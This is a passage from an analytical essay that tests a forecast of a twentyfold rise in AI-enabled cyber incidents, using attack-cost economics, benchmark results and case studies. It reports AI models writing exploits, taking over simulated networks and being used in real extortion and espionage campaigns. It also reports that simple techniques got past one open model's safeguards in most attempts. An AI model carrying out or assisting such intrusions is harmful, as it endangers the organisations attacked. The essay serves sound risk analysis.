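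The same can happen when a survey asks companies how many incidents they had. Suppose 1,000 companies each report two incidents in 2024. In 2025, 999 of them report two again, but the last has installed a new monitoring system and reports 8,000. The average rises from 2 to almost exactly 10, a fivefold increase, while the median, the figure for the company in the middle of the ranking, stays at 2. If Raheja took his figure from a survey, we would first need to know whether it was an average or a median.

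The most likely source seems to be a count from HPE's own security team, because a CISO sees that information every day. That count could have risen without any change in attackers' behaviour. In a hypothetical case, if buying Juniper gave the team a quarter more machines to watch, better detection doubled the share of intrusions it found, and a wider definition of an incident doubled the total again, the count would rise fivefold. HPE may also have faced a real surge that other companies did not. Raheja's figure could therefore be accurate for HPE, but it is very probably wrong for organisations in general.

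That weakens the forecast, because a twentyfold rise sounds less extraordinary if incidents have just risen fivefold. At the growth rate CERT-In recorded for 2025, incidents would take about eight years to reach twenty times their starting level. Even at the growth rate of Britain's nationally significant incidents, they would take more than three and a half years. For incidents to rise twentyfold in one year, generative AI would have to make growth speed up abruptly.

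## How generative AI lowers the cost of an attack

Raheja's second premise, that generative AI makes attacks cheaper, is much better supported than his claim about the past. Since 2024, researchers have measured what AI can do at several stages of an attack and how much it costs.

An attack takes money, working hours and skill, which the attacker has to learn or hire. A gang attacking a hospital must choose its target, write a lure, find or adapt an exploit, move through the network to the important machines, and turn its access into money. AI has reduced these requirements for the first four stages, in some cases enormously. Researchers have done little work on the last stage.

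The forecast measures growth from February 2026, so a saving that most criminals already had by then can't explain a later rise.

### Choosing targets and writing lures

Generative AI can't make mass phishing much cheaper, because sending one message to a million addresses cost almost nothing per address long before chatbots. Spear phishing, in which the sender tailors each message to one person, used to cost far more. To target a nurse, for example, somebody had to find out where she worked, who her manager was and what she would expect him to write to her about.

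Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could take over that work. They built a tool that gathers information about a person, profiles their weak points and sends them a personalised email. The experiment had 101 participants in four groups. Among those who got arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails from the AI tool alone, and 56% when a person helped the tool.

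If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and 12% is three of them. Even with groups this small, the gap between 12% and 54% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to establish that AI matched the experts, because the margin of error when comparing two groups of this size is nearly 30 percentage points.

The human experts also got a 54% click rate, so the improvement over arbitrary emails came from personalisation and did not depend on AI. AI lowered the cost of each message. Suppose an expert who earns $50 an hour spends half an hour on each one. At that click rate, each click costs about $46. If AI does the same job for 10 cents, each click costs about 19 cents, or 250 times less. These prices are invented, but any realistic prices would give a very large saving, because nearly all the cost of a handwritten spear-phishing email is labour.

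The saving supports the forecast less than its size suggests. It was already available in 2024, more than a year before Raheja spoke. Models write better now than they did then, but a click rate of 54% cannot double, so any larger increase would have to come from criminals sending more of these emails. Even after clicking, the nurse still has to type in her password.

### Finding and adapting exploits

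In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities, and it exploited 87% of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and open-source models exploited none, and the open-source vulnerability scanners that the researchers tried also failed. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the Illinois researchers' paper, reports an average cost of $3.52 per attempt. About 40% of attempts worked, so each successful exploit cost about $8.80. The 87% is higher because it counts every vulnerability that the agent exploited at least once in several attempts. The researchers estimated that a human expert at $50 an hour would need half an hour, which would cost $25.

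That makes AI only 2.8 times cheaper. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), from the same group, had found a bigger difference, with GPT-4 costing $9.81 per hacked website and a human analyst an estimated $80. Both comparisons use a measured cost for AI but a rough estimate for people, and neither counts the time spent building the agent.

By January 2026 models could handle much harder work. The security researcher Sean Heelan gave GPT-5.2 a difficult problem involving QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), he reported that the model produced a working exploit in just over three hours for about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents he ran in parallel. He cautioned that the equivalent programs in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as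 complex.

When Raheja gave his interview, AI could already write exploits cheaply for modest targets, but the big advances came later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release because of the model's hacking ability. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

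The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage over older ones lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

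Attackers often don't need to find flaws themselves, because vendors publish many flaws when they fix them and many customers are slow to update. For those flaws, most of the work is in writing the exploit, which is where Mythos Preview improved most. But AI saves attackers little work on old flaws, like those they tried to exploit on HPE's decoys, because working exploits already exist.

Later models went further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released later in 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 past vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. That score overstates the model's ability to exploit new flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, points out that the score fell to 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of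 898 vulnerabilities, the model scored 42.4%. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of those vulnerabilities can be exploited in the way the test requires, so the model succeeded on roughly two thirds of the ones it could have exploited.

The security-testing company Irregular tested the same model on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper at the same price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge). Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

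The most informative cost figures come from an Epoch AI experiment that imitated an unsophisticated hacker. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could take advantage of that delay. The model built a working attack for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

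The $1,000 excludes the cost of developing the attack. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, or over $16,000 for each version they broke. They spent about another $100,000 on Chrome without success. A criminal starting from scratch would face at least some similar costs and would not know beforehand which browser he would fail to break. Once one group has a working setup, though, it can sell or share it, and the next attack costs close to $1,000.

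These exploits also go out of date. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker who wants to keep attacking fully updated browsers has to keep paying for new ones. Even so, $1,000 is a small sum when spread over the possible victims among the browser's 200 million users.

### Moving through a network

Criminals who have stolen a password or hacked a laptop usually still have to reach the servers that hold what they want, such as a hospital's records. This can take a skilled person days.

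The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on simulated company networks. An attack on one of them, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, which at $50 an hour would be $1,000 of labour. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, the month of Raheja's interview, so at that time even the best models needed a person to complete an attack of this kind.

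Progress after that was fast. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Both networks were poorly defended, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models, made by OpenAI, took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours.

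Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. That $168 would pay a $50-an-hour expert for less than three and a half hours. In February of the forecast year, 2026, the best model would almost certainly have failed at this stage at any price. By December, a model could complete it for $168.

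A real attack would cost more, for several reasons that AISI lists. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, on a network with no cloud services or real users. It had also switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The most important omission from the cost estimate is a security team. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to notice intruders and remove them. If defenders stopped nine attempts in ten, the average cost of a success would rise from $168 to $1,680, and the attacker would also have to find a new way in after each failure. Newer models have improved little at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests of this skill, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 52%, against 51% for its predecessor, even though its scores on finding and exploiting flaws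 had risen sharply.

### Turning access into money

These tests all end before an attacker would be paid. In Zero Energy, the models only had to obtain one administrator's credentials. A ransomware gang at the same point still has to find files worth stealing, lock the systems, bargain with the hospital and convert the ransom into money it can spend without leading the police to its members.

Language models can probably help with some of this, such as sorting stolen files or writing to the victim in good English. Laundering looks harder to automate because it depends on people and companies willing to handle stolen money. Launderers also tend to charge a percentage, so their fee stays the same when the break-in gets cheaper. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and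 efficiency of their work. A gang that wants money therefore still has to collect it.

### Which models attackers can use

A low price in laboratory tests helps criminals only if they can get the model to carry out their requests. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own computers. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and ban the customers responsible. AISI turned such safeguards off for its tests, so an ordinary ChatGPT customer could not count on the $168 price.

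Developers lose most of this control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it on a private or rented machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and share copies, and that nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. A developer that discovers ransomware gangs using its open model can make the next version safer, but the gangs can keep using the old one.

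The delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one therefore gives defenders time to prepare. In mid-2026 AISI put this delay at four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure of six to seven months, dated 16 October 2026. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the higher October figure does not mean that open models were falling behind again.

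The leading open models in these comparisons came from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, though still well below the strongest closed American ones. GLM-5.3 followed in August. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that the new model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. In the team's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but the Firefox experiment also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, since Ament and colleagues met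 no refusals from the model or from any company that hosted it.

Open models are also cheaper to run. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released about five months later, which is a 45-fold drop. GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 in a similar comparison. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices and cover tasks that the closed models could already do. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as older closed models on The Last Ones.

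If the delay stays at six or seven months, a downloadable equivalent of the model that beat Zero Energy for $168 would appear around the middle of 2027, some months after the forecast year ends. For the last part of the forecast year, criminals had something closer to the Mythos Preview of April 2026. They also have other routes to the best models. In November the NCSC said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency mainly blamed ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a developer's own computers. The NCSC added that the tools these AI agents use give a typical attacker no capability he could not have had before, which suggests that for now criminals mostly gain lower costs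 and greater speed.

### How far the total cost can fall

When one price falls 45-fold, the total cost of an attack falls by less, because the attacker still has to pay for everything else. If AI eliminates 80% of the cost and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the total falls fivefold. A twentyfold fall requires eliminating 95% of the cost.

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about the limits to speeding up a program. If AI makes a share *s* of the cost *k* times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

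1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If the share of an attack's cost that generative AI reduces (*s*) is 95%, and that share falls by a factor of 20 (*k*), the total cost falls only by a factor of about 10. For the total to fall by a factor of 20, that 95% would have to drop to zero.

The table applies this, using invented amounts, to an imaginary ransomware attack that would cost $10,000 without AI. In this example, AI had already made targeting and lures twenty times cheaper by February 2026, and exploits and movement through the network become ten times cheaper over the following year.

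| Stage | Without AI | February 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | $1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Writing lures | $1,500 | $75 | $75 |
| Finding or adapting exploits | $3,000 | $3,000 | $300 |
| Moving through the network | $2,500 | $2,500 | $250 |
| Turning access into money | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$7,625** | **$2,675** |

The attack becomes 3.7 times cheaper overall, but only 2.9 times cheaper during the forecast year. By February 2027, three quarters of the gang's spending would go to the one stage that AI had not affected, so a better hacking model would hardly lower the cost further. Even if the first four stages cost nothing by then, the attack would become only 3.8 times cheaper over the year.

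The cost could fall much further under different assumptions. A vandal who only wants to knock the hospital offline, or a government that wants to read its records, has no ransom to collect. If the last row of the table were zero, the cost would drop from $5,625 to $675 over the year, a factor of more than eight. A gang might also find a cheaper way to make money from its access, such as selling it to another group.

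The calculation also assumes that the attacker could have carried out the attack without AI. Someone who cannot write an exploit or navigate a network would have had to hire people who can, which requires knowing such people and having their trust. His saving could be far more than twentyfold, because an attack he could not have managed before now costs a few thousand dollars. This is close to what Raheja meant when he said that generative AI lets more people attack. It is also the most plausible way cheaper tools could cause a surge in attacks, provided that enough of these people want to become criminals.

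## Whether cheaper attacks mean more attacks

Raheja's third premise is that criminals will carry out more attacks if each one costs them less. This is true only if cost was limiting how many they carried out.

### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money gains from an attack, on average, when the probability of success (*p*) times the payoff (*V*) is greater than the cost (*C*):

*p* × *V* > *C*

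If a gang has a 10% chance of getting $100,000 out of a hospital, the attack earns $10,000 on average, so it is profitable only if it costs less than that. Cormac Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) describes cost as "the principal brake on attacker effort". Herley includes the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. He argues that if attacks were free, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

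In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley used the same condition to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm each year. A criminal who knows the name of someone's dog can occasionally use it to get into that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth. A language model could now probably collect many of them cheaply from social media posts. Some careless habits that were safe because nobody could profitably exploit them may therefore become dangerous.

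The condition also changes what the imaginary ransomware attack in the previous section implies. That attack cost $7,625 in February 2026 and $2,675 a year later, including $2,000 each time for turning access into money. A gang spends that $2,000 only if it breaks in. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the average attempt costs $5,825 in February 2026 and $875 a year later. The smallest ransom worth pursuing then falls from $58,250 to $8,750, a factor of 6.7, while the cost of a completed attack falls by a factor of only 2.9.

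AI could also make more targets profitable by raising the gang's chance of breaking in. Doubling that chance would add as many profitable targets as halving the cost of an attempt.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, such as mass phishing, from targeted ones. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes effort for every victim. Herley said in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* that when an attack is scalable, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

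Targeted attacks reach far fewer people than mass attacks for the same money. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at the US minimum wage, would reach only 386 people for that sum. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalised ones, but a success rate 4.5 times higher does little to make up for the smaller reach. Targeted attackers therefore have to pick only victims worth far more than average.

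Personalised messages are still too expensive to send to everyone, even with generative AI. The spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. If personalisation had raised its success rate 4.5-fold, each email would have earned about three thousandths of a cent more. At the 10 cents per AI-written message assumed earlier, personalisation would cost more than 3,000 times that extra income.

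AI makes it profitable to attack targets of middling value. An expert who spends $25 of labour on a message needs to earn more than $25 from it on average. At 10 cents a message with AI, a criminal can target people who were not worth half an hour of an expert's time.

An AI agent that breaks into networks has a similar effect. Attacking each network still costs money ($168 in AISI's test), so the attack is still targeted in Herley's sense, but much cheaper. Exploits are different because a gang that has paid to develop one can use it on every unpatched machine.

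Phishing offers a partial test of whether cheaper attacks mean more attacks, because by 2024 AI could already write messages that people clicked on as often as those written by experts. If cost had been the main obstacle, personalised phishing should have multiplied in 2025. Yet Check Point's count of attempted attacks rose by only about 18% that year, and the FBI received slightly fewer complaints about phishing and spoofing.

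However, neither count separates personalised messages from mass ones. If one message in a thousand was personalised, a twentyfold rise in personalised messages would raise the total by only about 2%. The figures are therefore some evidence against a quick and general surge, but the messages that AI made cheaper could easily have surged without noticeably changing the totals.

### How many more targets become profitable

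When the cost of an attack falls, the number of new targets depends on how many organisations were just below the old threshold. Wealth is very unevenly spread: *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives the example that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Herley models such concentrated value with distributions that include the power law. Under a power law, the number of targets worth at least *V* is

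*N*(*V*) = *k* / *V*^*a*

where *k* is a constant and the exponent *a* measures how quickly targets become more common as their value falls. Suppose 1,000 organisations would each pay a ransom of at least $1 million. If *a* is 1, then 10,000 would pay at least $100,000. If *a* is 1.5, about 32,000 would, and if *a* is 0.5, only about 3,200.

An attack pays when *V* is greater than *C*/*p*. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* and the chance of success stays the same, the number of profitable targets grows by a factor of *f*^*a*. For that number to grow twentyfold, the cost must fall by a factor of 20^(1/*a*). The last column of the table shows how much the number would grow with the 6.7-fold fall in the imaginary gang's smallest worthwhile ransom.

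| Exponent *a* | Fall in cost needed for twenty times as many profitable targets | Growth in profitable targets after a 6.7-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1 | 20-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 1.5 | About 7-fold | 17-fold |
| 2 | About 4.5-fold | 44-fold |

So a fall in cost that AI could plausibly bring about within a year might be nearly enough for a twentyfold rise, or nowhere near enough, depending on *a*, which nobody seems to have measured for ransomware victims. A reasonable first guess is 1, because company revenues roughly follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, and ransoms have the same exponent if they rise in proportion to revenue. If ransoms rise more slowly than revenue, *a* is higher. For example, it is 1.5 if a company with eight times the revenue pays four times the ransom.

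The new victims would be much poorer than the old ones, and most would be small organisations, which often have no security staff. If *a* is 1 and no victim pays more than $100 million, lowering the smallest worthwhile ransom from $1 million to $50,000 raises the number of profitable targets twentyfold, but raises the total ransom money available from them by only about 65%. Incidents could therefore rise twentyfold with only a fairly modest rise in criminals' income.

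A power law can't hold indefinitely, because the number of organisations to attack is finite. If more than 5% of them are already profitable to attack, the number of profitable targets can't grow twentyfold, although gangs could attack the same ones more often.

Gangs also have to find the profitable targets. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 is worth attacking and a gang needs one attack in 20 to succeed. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* shows that the gang must then look for features that are 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest. If cheaper attacks allowed it to break even with one success in 400, features 25 times more common would be enough. Cheaper attacks therefore let criminals be much less selective, which increases the number of failed attempts as well as victims.

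### What else holds criminals back

A profitable target is safe as long as nobody has the time and skill to attack it. Herley pointed out that even if there were two million attackers, internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. He assumed two billion users, and there are more now.

AI agents could relieve this shortage by letting one criminal run many attacks at once and letting people with little training take part. Hackers can download free programs, such as ARTEX, that direct AI agents through several stages of an attack. The FBI has warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets simultaneously, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

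Criminals who have the software may not know how to use it, though. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, quotes Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, as saying that criminals were still working out how to run these free programs. On Russian-language forums, people were asking for tutors, offering to work for nothing to learn, and looking for AI models without safeguards.

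This suggests that plenty of people want to attack and that a lack of skill still stops many of them, though Gray gave no figures, so the number is unclear. He was watching for services that would run the software for a fee, as ransomware developers already do for less skilled criminals. If such services become common, the number of attackers could rise quickly. But in December 2026, about ten weeks before the end of the forecast year, Gray still described them as a future development.

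Gangs can also run out of people to deal with their victims. On 29 October, an American firm told the Israeli security company Sygnia that a gang was demanding a ransom. When the firm tried to pay, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, described the case to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). This is a single anecdote, but it fits the argument that cheaper break-ins leave the later stages of an attack as the bottleneck.

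A bottleneck of this kind limits a gang's income more than it limits the number of incidents. A gang that can negotiate with 20 victims a month would break into about 20 networks when break-ins are expensive. If break-ins cost almost nothing, it could break into 400, look at the files, and negotiate only with the 20 victims most likely to pay a lot. Incidents would rise twentyfold while negotiations stayed the same.

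Laundering imposes a similar limit. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form the bank cannot recover. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* reports that a mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce, so the supply of mules, not of passwords, limits this kind of theft. Ransomware gangs largely avoid the problem by demanding cryptocurrency, but they still have to turn it into money they can spend.

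The payoff can also fall. If the share of ransomware victims who pay dropped from the 31% in Verizon's latest data to 20%, the average payoff from a break-in would fall by more than a third. The cost of an attack would then have to fall by the same proportion to keep the number of profitable targets level. A gang might attack more victims to maintain its income, but only if the extra attacks were still profitable.

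More attacks can lower the payoff from each one. Herley argued that when criminals automate an attack, they flood the market with what they steal, and prices drop. Stolen passwords or patient records would lose value if twenty times as many came up for sale. Ransoms would be less affected, because a hospital that pays one is buying back its own files.

Large-scale attacks are also hard to hide, so they alert defenders and, as Herley noted, other would-be attackers. Both seem to have happened with ARTEX. The FBI and Microsoft published warnings about it within weeks of each other, and any criminal who read the news could learn from the same publicity that the program was worth trying.

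These limits on making money don't apply to vandals or spies. A government may spend more on an attack than any gang would, but its budget and staff are still limited, so cheaper attacks could let it spy on more targets.

### What it means for AI to cause an incident

Suppose a country had 1,000 incidents last year and 1,100 this year, and investigators found signs of AI in 550 of this year's. AI was involved in half of this year's incidents, but if nothing else changed, it added only 100. The other 450 that involved AI would have happened anyway. Raheja's forecast is about the total number of incidents, so it depends on how many AI adds.

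Three possible tests for whether AI caused an incident are:

- Use: the attackers used AI for some part of the attack.
- Necessity: they could not have carried out the attack without AI.
- Profit: they could have carried it out without AI, but it would have cost more than they could expect to gain.

An incident that passes only the use test may add nothing to the total, because it might have happened anyway. The other tests identify incidents that would not otherwise have happened.

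If a clinic would pay a ransom of $30,000 and a gang has a 10% chance of breaking in, the gang's expected income from an attempt is $3,000. Without AI, an average attempt in the earlier example costs $8,200, so the gang leaves the clinic alone. At the February 2027 cost of $875, the attempt passes the profit test and the gang attacks, although it had the necessary skills all along.

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends partly on how much of the criminal's time it takes. A hacker who can attack only one company a week will choose the richest, even if attacking the next ten would also be profitable. If an AI agent lets him attack all eleven, the other ten become worth attacking because he no longer has to give up a richer victim to do so.

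Investigators can sometimes find evidence that an attacker used AI, such as records of requests to a model, but they can't observe what the attacker would have done without it. Judgements about whether AI was necessary for an attack, or made it profitable, are therefore always partly guesswork.

#### The withdrawn study of ransomware

An even looser standard than the use test can produce large numbers. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues examined 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024. They linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that they said used AI. In the paper's summary, they restated this as "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

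The 2,272 incidents equal the combined total for eight groups that the paper lists, from LockBit with 815 to Funksec with 74. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted every recorded attack by a listed group as AI-enabled. If a LockBit member had once asked a chatbot to translate an email, this method could have attributed all 815 of the group's attacks to AI. Removing LockBit from the list would cut the share from 81% to 52%.

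The paper also calls WannaCry and NotPetya examples of AI-powered attacks. Both were programs released in 2017, years before ChatGPT, that spread themselves by following fixed instructions.

Security researchers criticized the paper after it became widely known. Kevin Beaumont, a professional incident investigator, called its findings almost complete nonsense, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that serious incident-response companies all gave the same familiar causes for break-ins, such as stolen passwords and unpatched internet-facing devices.

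Beaumont's list describes how attackers got in, which does not exclude AI, since a criminal can use AI to exploit an old flaw faster. But the paper needed evidence that this had happened. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that specialists could not tell how the paper had established that AI was involved at all. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

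Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cyber risk management products. As with HPE, that is a reason to check the claim but not to reject it, and this claim failed the check.

### Attacks in which AI took part

Better evidence comes from individual cases. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment for keeping it secret. Claude helped with the break-ins and with the last stage of the attack, the extortion, by analysing the victims' finances to suggest how much to ask for.

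This case clearly passes the use test. Gangs extorted money with stolen data long before generative AI, and some of the demands in this case exceeded $500,000, so a skilled team could probably have made money from the same victims by hand. But one person could hardly have attacked so many at once without AI. AI probably added some victims, though nobody can say which of the 17 would otherwise have escaped.

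In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. Anthropic later wrote that the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did, but was distinct because an AI agent coordinated them.

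A state with trained hackers could have run such a campaign without AI, so it probably fails the necessity test. The profit test is hard to apply to spies, who do not sell what they steal. These spies may have attacked 30 organisations because AI made it cheap, or may have planned to attack them anyway.

Both cases came before Raheja's interview, so they are part of the baseline for his forecast of a twentyfold rise. A third was still under way when he spoke. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, in 55 countries. Amazon's security team, which reported the campaign, judged that the attacker had limited skills and relied on commercial AI services to make up for them.

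The attacker got in through weak passwords, which ordinary automated programs have been able to guess for decades, so the break-ins did not strictly require AI. But this attacker may have needed AI to write the programs or plan what to do next. Of the three cases, this one is the largest and most clearly supports Raheja's point that AI lets more people attack, though the 600 devices may belong to fewer than 600 victims.

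The next case began in mid-October 2026, well inside the forecast year. An attacker has since compromised at least 22 organisations by targeting the servers they use to manage Check Point security products. Jones (2026), in *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers*, reports that the victims include energy, transport, finance and government bodies in countries such as Britain, the United States, Germany and India. The attacker exploited known flaws, including some catalogued in 2024 and 2025. The campaign passes the use test but probably not the necessity test, because people could have exploited such flaws without AI. Whether it passes the profit test depends on how much labour AI saved.

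Some public statements about attacks mention AI without specifying what it did. In December, Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the month before used AI. That could mean an agent ran the whole operation, or that someone used a chatbot to write one email.

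#### The CISA alert

The broadest official account is *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 1 December by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used programs like ARTEX. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

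According to CISA, these programs let attackers work faster and at a greater scale, which increases the number of organisations they target, but do not change the techniques they use or the flaws they look for. This is the most direct official support for Raheja's third premise, because CISA is saying that attackers who can do more with the same effort are in fact attacking more organisations.

But the alert gives no count for 2026 or any earlier year, so the size of the increase is unclear. A CISA spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had been affected. "Numerous" could mean 20 incidents or 2,000. The alert also refers to organisations targeted, and many of those may have kept the attackers out.

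CISA's account makes it hard to apply the necessity test to an incident without knowing who carried it out. If the techniques are old, a skilled hacker could have done the same thing by hand, but the beginners in the FBI's warning could not have. Both kinds of attacker seem to use the programs. Greig reports that Microsoft had seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using ARTEX. An incident in which such a group used ARTEX may well have happened without it, but an identical one carried out by a beginner probably would not have.

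European agencies described similar attacks in late November. Otto reports that Switzerland had just confirmed its first cases in which an AI agent helped with a break-in, affecting at least two sectors. Italy's agency had seen AI agents compromise large numbers of systems within hours, and said the agents gave less experienced attackers a reach they had rarely had before. Earlier Swiss cases may have gone unrecognised, but if attacks by AI agents had been common in Switzerland for most of the year, its agency would probably have confirmed one sooner.

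Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, made nearly the same argument as Raheja. If autonomous attacks become available "at bargain prices", she said, Germany may have to prepare for an "avalanche" of them. Unlike Raheja, she gave no number and made the condition explicit.

The known campaigns are still small compared with what a twentyfold rise would require. Verizon's latest annual collection contains about 22,000 confirmed breaches, and twenty times as many would be 440,000. An increase of that size in a single year would take about 19,000 campaigns like the one against Check Point servers. It would take nearly 700 like the FortiGate campaign, even if every device in that campaign had belonged to a different organisation. Investigators have surely missed many AI-assisted attacks, but the total could be near 440,000 only if they had missed almost all of them.

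## How many attempted attacks become incidents

Raheja's fourth premise is that defences will not absorb the extra attacks. The number of incidents equals the number of attempted attacks (*A*) times the conversion rate (*r*), which is the share of attempts that become incidents:

incidents = *A* × *r*

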